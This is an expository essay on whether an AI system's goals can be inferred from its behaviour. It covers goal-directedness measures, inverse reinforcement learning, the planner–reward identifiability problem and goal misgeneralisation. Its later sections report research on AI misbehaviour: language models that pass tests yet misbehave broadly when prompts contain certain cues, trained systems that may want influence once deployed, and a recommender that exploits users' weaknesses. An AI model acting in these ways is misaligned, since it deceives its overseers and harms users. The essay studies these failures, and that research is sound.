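Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise both attempts to find goals inside a system and attempts to infer them from behaviour. Most of their behavioural examples are variations on the mouse.

In one of them there is no cheese, so all the mouse's strategies are equally good at getting it, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive and, as it stands, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This is a fair objection to the definition in words, because we can predict a wandering mouse perfectly well by supposing that it is optimising something it cannot affect, but it does not apply to the formula. Every policy gets no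 cheese, so the most random policy at that level is to choose every move at random. Predictions based on that policy are no better than guesses, so the formula gives every mouse a score of 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the score of 0 but object that it is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a problem only if 0 means that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn against reading it that way, since a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there isn't one. A hungry mouse and a bored one may behave alike in an empty maze, but we can put cheese in the maze to tell them apart.

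In another example a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores 0 for anything it has no causal influence over, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this covers the case. We could describe falling in from the left and from the right as different states that the mouse chooses between, even if they are equally good. The formula still gives 0 on this description, because a utility function that values both states equally is constant. The description matters only when we don't know the utility function and search for the one that fits best. A mouse that always goes left then scores 1 bit for falling in from the left if our variables distinguish the two sides, but 0 if they record only whether it fell in. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that our choice of variables affects the answer here, as MacDermott and colleagues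 also say.

Their most serious objection concerns how finely we specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? If there is one kind of cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants cheddar will get the same scores. But we can vary the cheese. Suppose it is cheddar half the time and brie the other half. One mouse always goes towards the cheese, whichever kind it is, and another always goes towards cheddar but moves at random when there is brie. Applying the formula gives these scores:

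| | Score for getting any cheese | Score for getting cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that follows both kinds | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Mouse that follows only cheddar | 0.19 bits | 0.5 bits |

The goal "any cheese" better predicts the first mouse's behaviour, and "cheddar" better predicts the second's. We can therefore tell a broad goal from a narrow one by testing the animal in situations where the two goals would lead to different behaviour.

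However, a narrow goal can also seem to explain behaviour better than it does. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the target area from one square to four. The agents acted optimally for whatever target they had. Their scores for reaching the target fell as it grew, because more policies could reach it, so success was less impressive. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the agents' behaviour, the scores stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest target squares, so they looked strongly directed towards those squares specifically. An observer who always preferred the highest-scoring goal would conclude that the agents did not care about the other target squares, although reaching one of those would have counted just as much.

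Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze, each trying to predict what the other will do, and argue that the calculations soon become intractable. This would limit what we can compute without showing that there is nothing to measure, and they themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. We can simplify the problem by treating the second mouse's habits as part of the first mouse's surroundings, although we would then learn little about what the first would do if those habits changed.

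They infer from this that a score reveals only how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing about an objective property of the system. This seems too strong. Once we fix the maze, the variables and the utility function, the cheddar-loving mouse scores no more than 0.19 for cheese in general, no matter who observes it. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but we don't usually call speed subjective. For cars, though, the road is the standard reference, whereas behaviour alone does not give us a standard choice of variables for goals.

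Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run realistic simulations of many interacting agents, and to look for features such as persistence without trying to identify each agent's goal. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But to call an agent persistent, we have to say what it keeps trying to do. If we block the mouse's path and it takes another route, we count that as persistence only if we think it is still after the cheese.

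## Can an algorithm separate an agent's goal from its mistakes?

Engineers often train an artificial agent by rewarding it for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. In chess the reward is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward for scrambling an egg is much harder to write down, although most people could show a robot how to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer a reward function, a numerical scoring of situations and actions that represents the demonstrator's goal. The robot can then pursue the same goal in kitchens where it has seen no demonstrations.

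Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

An algorithm that infers a reward from behaviour has to assume something about how the two are related. It usually assumes that people choose whatever brings them the most reward over time, or come close to doing so. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that when a model leaves out beliefs and constraints, their effects can be mistaken for part of the reward, much as Sam's false belief about the wasabi looked like a taste for it.

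### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if an agent is perfectly rational, many reward functions fit what it does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted this when they introduced the problem in 2000. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which fits every policy, just as a utility function that gives every bundle the same score fits any set of purchases.

We can also double all the rewards without changing which behaviour is best, just as we can give prices in pence instead of pounds. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference, provided the agent cannot affect how long the task lasts. But if a mouse can leave a maze and gets an extra point for every step it spends there, it has a reason to stay.

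A less obvious change is potential shaping. Suppose that a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much as a reward now. We give each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ the amount

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. A mouse then gets an extra 9 points for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for each further step it spends there, and loses 10 for leaving. If it goes in and comes straight out, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9 because it comes a step later, so it cancels the gain. If the mouse stays for ever, its losses of 1 per step also add up to 9 after discounting. For a mouse that starts outside the kitchen, the additions cancel out whatever it does. They cannot affect what it should do, so nobody could tell from its behaviour whether its reward included them.

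### Changing the maze

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this ambiguity an observer could remove by watching the same agent in several environments. They describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* in a grid. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like another square, *y*, a little and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen its path. We can tell the difference by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is eleven steps away and *y* is four, it must care about *y*, and we also learn something about how much.

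An experimenter with complete control over the environment could do much better. She could first make the agent choose between pairs of situations until she found the ones it likes best and least. Then she could offer it a choice between any other situation and a gamble on those two, and adjust the odds until it was indifferent. Economists measure utility in a similar way. Each experiment can test many situations at once and halve the remaining uncertainty about each. For a hundred situations, she would need about seven experiments to find the best, about seven to find the worst, and ten more to measure the value of all the others to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and the worst.

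Amin and Singh think it unrealistic to expect so much control, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points. They prove that choosing each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible works nearly as well as any other strategy, if the experimenter can run somewhat more experiments.

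The zero reward will still fit however many environments she tries, and so will any rescaled version of the true reward, or one with a constant added. Amin and Singh treat the choice of scale as a choice of units, and they ask an algorithm to succeed only with agents that are not indifferent to everything. Potential shaping doesn't arise in their setting, because they assume that a reward depends only on where the agent is, and the mouse's bonus also depends on where it came from. If we allow such rewards, rebuilding the maze cannot expose the bonus, because it cancels out in any maze. It would stop cancelling only if the mouse discounted the future differently. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, going in and out of the kitchen gains 9 points and loses only 5, so the mouse would do it just for the points.

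Later work shows that an observer may not need to design the experiments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which an observer can infer a reward, up to a constant, from the behaviour of two agents who share it but act in sufficiently different environments. But both papers assume that the agents do what is best by their own rewards, and Howard may not be doing that when he books his injections and then refuses them.

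### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat a policy as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The reward function represents the agent's goal, and the planner represents how well or badly the agent pursues it, including any biases. To separate Howard's goal from his mistakes, an algorithm has to find both his reward function and his planner from his policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm is given the whole policy, so more observation would not help.

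Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The one-line proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward is, so we can pair that planner with any reward function.

Howard's case has only two situations. In March he can book the injections or not, and in June, at the clinic, he can have them or refuse. His policy is to book the injections and then refuse them. We can score each action by how well it serves his goal, ignoring what happens later. Each row of the table combines a planner with a reward function, and all five combinations produce his policy.

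| Planner | Reward for booking | Reward for not booking | Reward for having the injection | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible until he sees the needle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Foolish until he sees the needle | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The greedy planner takes the action with the higher reward, and the anti-greedy planner takes the one with the lower reward. The indifferent planner books and refuses regardless of the rewards. In the top row, Howard wants a long life, and his planner picks the better action in March and the worse one in June, which is how most of us would describe him. In the bottom row, he wants an early death, so booking is a mistake and refusing at the clinic is the better choice.

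Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the three middle rows degenerate. We can construct such pairs for any policy by combining the indifferent planner with the zero reward, by combining the greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does, or by reversing both parts of the greedy pair.

The planners are not just different names for the same thing, because they disagree about what Howard would do if he wanted something else.

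| Planner | If he wanted a long life | If he wanted an early death |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible until he sees the needle | Books, then refuses | Does not book, but would have the injection |
| Indifferent | Books, then refuses | Books, then refuses |
| Greedy | Books and has the injection | Does not book, and would refuse |
| Anti-greedy | Does not book, and would refuse | Books and has the injection |
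| Foolish until he sees the needle | Does not book, but would have the injection | Books, then refuses |

If we could choose Howard's goal and watch him pursue it, we could rule out most of these planners. But we see him with only one goal, and we don't know what it is.

If each of the four actions has a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of four possible policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of them assign Howard's policy of booking and then refusing. If we started out thinking all the planners equally likely, whatever the reward function, watching Howard wouldn't change our opinion of what he wants.

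Watching him in more situations would not change this. A record of what he does in a thousand clinics is only a longer policy, and we can construct the same degenerate pairs for it. The problem also has practical consequences. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to take Howard to his appointment but does not know whether he wants a long life or an early death. It can expect to get him half of what is at stake by tossing a coin, and no other way of choosing guarantees more. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a more general theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

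### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out the degenerate pairs by preferring simpler hypotheses, as scientists usually do, even though the pairs look contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits Howard's behaviour takes a million bits to describe. A program can calculate his policy from that pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short instruction. Given the policy, another short instruction constructs any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for instance, needs a reward that gives 1 point for what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the larger reward. Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most a million bits plus the length of these instructions,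 so it is almost as simple as the simplest pair.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stood for the sensible description of Howard and everything else took pages. The proof therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, those in which the conversions never add more than some number of bits, *c*. Armstrong and Mindermann do not say how large *c* may be, only that it should seem low enough, so the result depends on a judgement about which languages are reasonable. The restriction is still fair, since any ordinary language has short ways to reverse a sign or find the larger of two numbers.

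The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is any further from it. Even a small difference in complexity can matter a great deal. If each extra bit makes a hypothesis half as plausible, a sensible pair only 20 bits shorter than its rivals would be about a million times more plausible than each of them. To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments.

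One argument is that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include such details. This argument is not very convincing on its own, because a degenerate pair also has to reproduce the person's policy, which already includes what the person would pay for chocolate and for wine.

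Their better argument is that even someone who knew the policy would still have to make many choices about which parts of it to count as mistakes. People disagree about those choices. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If no short rule settles such questions, the sensible pair has to contain the answers as well as the policy. That seems likely, but nobody can prove it without defining "sensible", and Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a definition would probably solve the original problem.

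*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) later treats it as established that people's preferences and irrationalities together are more complex than their policy. We can certainly be more uncertain about the pair than about the policy, since the pair determines the policy and many pairs determine the same one. But we can't infer from this how long a description the sensible pair needs.

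Even without the conjecture, simplicity gives us little help in deciding whether a man wants to live and panics at the clinic, or wants to die and comes to his senses there. These explanations, the top and bottom rows of the first table, differ only by a reversal of both the planner and the reward, so their complexity is nearly the same in a reasonable language.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring a simple reward function does not exclude the zero reward, since none is simpler, and requiring a simple planner does not exclude the greedy one, which is very simple. If we required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we could use one degenerate pair for some situations and another for the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time does not exclude the degenerate pairs, provided that a planner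 can inspect the program that computes the reward.

### A Howard who cannot fail

The greedy pair gives Howard a point for whatever he does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much more reward it could expect from the best policy than from its own. Under the greedy pair, Howard's regret is always zero, so he is perfectly rational by construction. Korsgaard objected to the same feature in the view that a person's end is whatever she pursues, and Shah's utility function for the twitching robot works the same way.

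Korsgaard, however, objects to a theory on which something like the greedy pair is true by definition, because it makes failure impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann instead assume that Howard has a particular goal and pursues it more or less well, and ask whether anyone could discover that goal from his policy. The same policy also fits the anti-greedy pair, on which he gets everything wrong, and the indifferent pair, on which he has nothing to get wrong. Their difficulty is that his behaviour is compatible with any amount of failure. If we somehow learned which pair was correct, we could calculate Howard's regret, but Korsgaard would still ask why he ought to reduce it.

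Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". This is a little misleading, since for Hume, a man's wanting to live is simply a fact about him, not an "ought". Hume's point is still relevant because we need a standard of rational conduct to call part of the man's conduct a mistake, and his conduct doesn't supply one.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

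People separate each other's goals from their mistakes every day, and they often agree about the results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and they include assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is Lewis's principle of charity, under which an interpreter attributes to a person the desires that the person ought to have. Gorman and Armstrong give a more everyday example, that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They think a complete list would be far too long for programmers to write by hand.

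An example about poker shows how much the inference depends on these assumptions. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats it. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is going by the odds, which favour her, or perhaps she loves him, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but calling is rational under either one, given what she would believe in each case. We could try to tell which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret a person's behaviour in other circumstances.

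Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation that shows what is at stake. A system recommends one video a day to a user. Five numbers describe what she enjoys, and five more describe how easily various tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on her. Each video has ten corresponding numbers. The chance that she watches a video to the end is

e^(−*a*² − *b*²),

where *a* is the distance between the video and her tastes, and *b* is the distance between the video and her weaknesses. If we exchanged *a* and *b*, she would be just as likely to finish any given video, so her viewing history cannot show which of the ten numbers are tastes. But only *a* affects how much good the video does her. A system that knew all ten numbers, and tried only to get its videos watched, succeeded about 77 per cent of the time and left users worse off than if they had done something else. Another system chose whichever video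 the user would like best. People finished only about 46 per cent of its videos, but they were better off.

### Modelling the mistakes

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to specify in advance what kinds of mistake an agent might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an algorithm that infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and its inconsistency over time. The agents in the paper discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of something *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures their impatience. Such an agent can change its mind as a reward comes closer, like Sugden's man who plans to wait an extra day for £101 but takes the £100 when the time comes.

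Suppose someone with *k* at 1 is looking for lunch, and values a vegetarian café at 15 and a doughnut shop at 10. The café is six steps away, and she passes the shop after four. At the start, the café is worth 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1, and the shop is worth 10 ÷ 5, or 2, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café only 15 ÷ 3, or 5, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call an agent Naive if it does not predict this change. A Sophisticated agent predicts it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop, much as Howard might ask his brother to ignore his protests.

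In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop on two of three trips and took a longer route to the café on the third. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the third trip as noise. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, since an agent that liked doughnuts best would be unlikely to take a longer route to avoid them. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also chose the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split. It is weak evidence that people agree with the algorithm, but it suggests that they don't just count choices.

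Several explanations often remain. If the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, the agent may have been avoiding doughnuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Both the algorithm and the people in the experiments took these possibilities into account.

Evans and colleagues avoid the degenerate pairs by excluding them from their model. The model assumes that every agent has some beliefs, some discount rate and some random noise, and otherwise tries to get what it values. They also define an agent's preferences as what it values before discounting, so giving in to doughnuts counts as a mistake. Sugden would say that the agent wanted the café and then wanted doughnuts. Both descriptions fit all three trips, so whether the algorithm classes the doughnuts as a mistake depends on how its designers defined preference.

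Other researchers allow for agents that do not plan far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must collect keys and unlock doors to reach one of several coloured gems. It uses its only key on a door near the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two more keys first, and gets stuck. An agent that wanted the blue gem and planned perfectly would not do this. Tan and colleagues assume that an agent searches for a plan within a limited budget, follows the incomplete plan as far as it goes, and then searches again. Such an agent might well make this mistake while trying to reach the blue gem, and the algorithm correctly infers that goal.

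An algorithm can therefore infer a goal that an agent fails to reach, as Davidson and Lewis thought an interpreter could, but only by assuming how the agent plans. If it assumed that the agent planned perfectly, it would have to look for a goal that the agent would serve by getting stuck behind a door. The model would not help with Howard, because he knows exactly what he has to do next.

A different approach is to learn the planner from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or someone can label it, then training a model to infer the reward from the behaviour. These examples show how an agent pursues a goal we know it has, which was missing from the second table. For instance, we might pay Howard to solve puzzles and see what mistakes he makes. But we would have to assume that he wants the money, and that he makes the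 same kinds of mistakes at the clinic as he does with puzzles.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most algorithms for inferring rewards use a much simpler model of error. They assume the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action and β controls how reliably it chooses well. If a mouse goes towards the cheese nine times in ten and away from it otherwise, *Q* must be higher for going towards it by ln 9 ÷ β, or about 2.2 ÷ β.

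Rawat and Rust point out that economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In economists' models, the agent always chooses what is best, but some of what it cares about varies from moment to moment and the observer cannot see it. On this interpretation, the mouse went the other way the tenth time because something we cannot see made that the better choice. If both interpretations give the same probabilities, we cannot tell from any amount of data whether the mouse makes mistakes or never does. Rawat and Rust say both fields still face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

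In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combined and extended several years of their work on what such models can establish. If the noisy model is exactly right, the remaining ambiguity is mild, consisting of potential shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward unchanged. For example, an action that leads to heads or tails with equal probability might earn 1 point either way, or 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Neither kind of change affects how policies rank in that environment. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, because an observer sees which actions are best but usually cannot tell how the others compare.

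The model is never exactly right, so Skalse and Abate also worked out how wrong it can be before the inference fails. An observer who uses the noisy model can be mistaken about β and still rank all policies correctly, but any other mistake about the agent's behaviour can make her ranking wrong. If she only wants to identify the best policies, she can be wrong about much more, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal has no such margin for error.

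The most worrying results concern an observer's mistakes about how much an agent discounts the future or about what its actions lead to. Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the probabilities of an action's outcomes, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The mouse in the kitchen shows how a small difference in discounting can matter so much. Suppose the kitchen's potential is 1,000 instead of 10, so that entering gains 900 points and leaving loses 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is discounted to 900, so the two still cancel out. At 0.89, it is discounted to 890, so going in and straight out again gains 10 points, and a mouse that would otherwise look for cheese worth 1 point will run in and out of the kitchen instead. For the same reason, a reward that an observer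 has inferred correctly in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another.

These theorems describe the worst case, so they do not show that an algorithm will usually be so badly wrong. Someone who assumed that mice get no enormous bonus for entering kitchens would avoid this particular error. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who tested many models of human bias from psychology. The inferred rewards were sometimes far off when the algorithm used the wrong model of bias, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

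## Does a goal inferred in one setting predict behaviour in another?

People usually infer a goal because they want to know what an agent will do next. If a mouse has gone to the cheese in every maze so far, we expect it to look for the cheese in a new one. But if the cheese has always been in the top right corner, the mouse may have been heading for the corner. Both goals fit every run, and they lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else.

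*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new setting keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

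An agent that misses the coin might instead be bad at finding coins in unfamiliar places. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path: that it is aiming for a particular place, or that it is aiming for nothing. On a small grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went straight to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck because its starting point had changed. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

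We know that the CoinRun agent was not after the coin, but we don't know what it was after. It could have been running to the right or running to the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. This is evidence against the wall being its goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent was moving right or getting away from the start, because every level starts at the left.

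In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. A third agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. It seems to have learned to pursue a means as if it were an end.

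### How much variety is enough?

A small change to the training levels can often prevent the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed at random in 2 per cent of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with the coin at varying points, but only within the last fifth of the level, went on to collect coins anywhere.

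Without such variety, ordinary training does little to correct the agent. Suppose the coin is off the agent's route in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses all 10 points in that level but still averages 9.99 points per level, compared with 10 for an agent that goes for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore recommends training methods that look for the situations in which an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

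In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. They state as a lemma that, when training is ambiguous, a method that could produce any agent that does well in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In their example, engineers train a system to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human expert who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system may learn to say whether the code is correct or to say what the expert would say, and these answers differ only when a bug is too subtle for the expert to notice.

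The lemma does not imply that the wrong goal is likely. It assumes a training method that favours no successful agent over another, whereas real methods favour some goals over others. Knowing which goals they favour would help us predict what an agent will do in a new setting.

### Using an agent's training to predict it

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities of this kind. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black diamonds in mazes. Some agents had one target, and others had two in sequence. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, most of which it had never met. The choices were surprisingly orderly. The researchers estimated a single score for each object from three-quarters of the pairs. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly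 predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

Agents that were later trained on a second target also continued to favour features of the first. A simple model of how training changes an agent's preferences, fitted only to agents with one target, predicted the choices of agents with two targets better than the alternatives tested. An observer who knows how an agent was trained can therefore predict things that its behaviour in training would not reveal. But such predictions may not carry over to other kinds of agent. These agents generally relied more on shape than colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem went by colour.

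Language models can also behave well in training and differently elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels. Someone who had seen only its answers to A questions would have concluded that the model was trying to answer correctly. The researchers deliberately built in this failure, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not that it is common.

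Training a language model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides a less contrived case by examining three common remedies for this problem. The treated models could look repaired in standard tests and still misbehave just as broadly when the prompt contained certain cues, which are hard to list in advance.

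Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well such side effects can be predicted. They trained language models to show more of one trait from a list of 24 and measured how the other traits changed. For example, training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best predictor of how training on examples would change one model was how the same training had changed other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, based on a description of the experiment without any results, reached about 0.35 at best. As with the maze agents, the results of similar training were more informative than reasoning about what the traits mean.

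The question matters more for systems that can think about their own training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could all produce the behaviour that training favours. A system might want influence once deployed, want something else that this influence would help it get, or have a mix of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. A related forum post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that systems with different motives could behave almost identically in training and have very different effects afterwards.

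### When the goal is already known

All these cases leave some doubt about what the agent is after. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even if we knew a rational agent's goal, we often could not predict its behaviour in a new setting, because we would still not know what it believes.

The assumptions are generous to the observer. The agent has a world model, an account of what causes what, and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, so it is never irrational. The agent is also "grounded", which means that its beliefs about the results of each decision are accurate in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer knows the agent's utility function and has unlimited data from that setting, in which the agent has tried every decision.

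Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if, after the setting changes, an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of having as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works for patients with good and with poor blood pressure. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

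The table divides the patients into five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see directly. The last two columns give two world models the system might have.

| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug: first model | What works with the drug: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
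| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| Patients who recover | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens without the drug, so both fit all the data. With the drug, a system with the first model will choose B, and a system with the second will choose A. We could not tell which model a system has from its choices for the original patients, because with either model it would have chosen B for a patient it knew nothing else about.

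We can work out how far apart the possible models are. The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already good. Treatment B works for all of them and A for half, which gives B a lead equal to 20 per cent of all patients. The system could believe anything about how the treatments would work for the other 60 per cent once they take the drug. In the worst case for B, it believes A would cure all of them and B none, so B's overall lead is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. In the worst case for A, it believes the opposite, so A's lead is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one stayed ahead even in its worst case, and neither does.

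The paper's first theorem generalises this reasoning. An observer can rule out a decision if, and only if, some alternative would still look better to the agent even if every case the data don't settle turned out against that alternative. Otherwise, there are always two world models that fit all the observations but imply different answers about which decision is better. What the observer can predict therefore depends largely on how often the old setting already resembled the new one. If the success rates among patients with good blood pressure stayed the same, the observer could predict that the system would choose B once more than two-thirds of patients had good blood pressure without the drug, but could predict nothing if no patients did.

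This uncertainty arises because choice depends on belief as well as desire, and an agent's accurate beliefs about one setting do not determine its beliefs about another. It is different from the ambiguity of rewards, since everyone agrees that the system wants patients to recover. The observer could not remove the uncertainty just by running a trial of the second drug. The trial would show which treatment works better with that drug, but the system might still believe the opposite unless it also learned the results.

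The limits widen if we relax the assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the original patients may be off by a total of 10 percentage points, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88. They also widen if the system pursues its own notion of recovery, which matches the official one in at least 90 per cent of the cases where a patient officially recovers. Without an assumption about how the two notions are related, the observer again knows nothing.

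But the theorem allows for every world model that fits the data, however odd. Trained systems probably generalise in only some of the possible ways, as the orderly choices of the maze agents suggest. An observer who knows something about how such systems usually generalise can make predictions that the theorem does not guarantee.

### Which observations help?

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that the causes of patients' blood pressure will be different, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision the system might make, whatever the data. Knowing how common good and poor blood pressure will be among the new patients can help the observer, provided the system knows this too.

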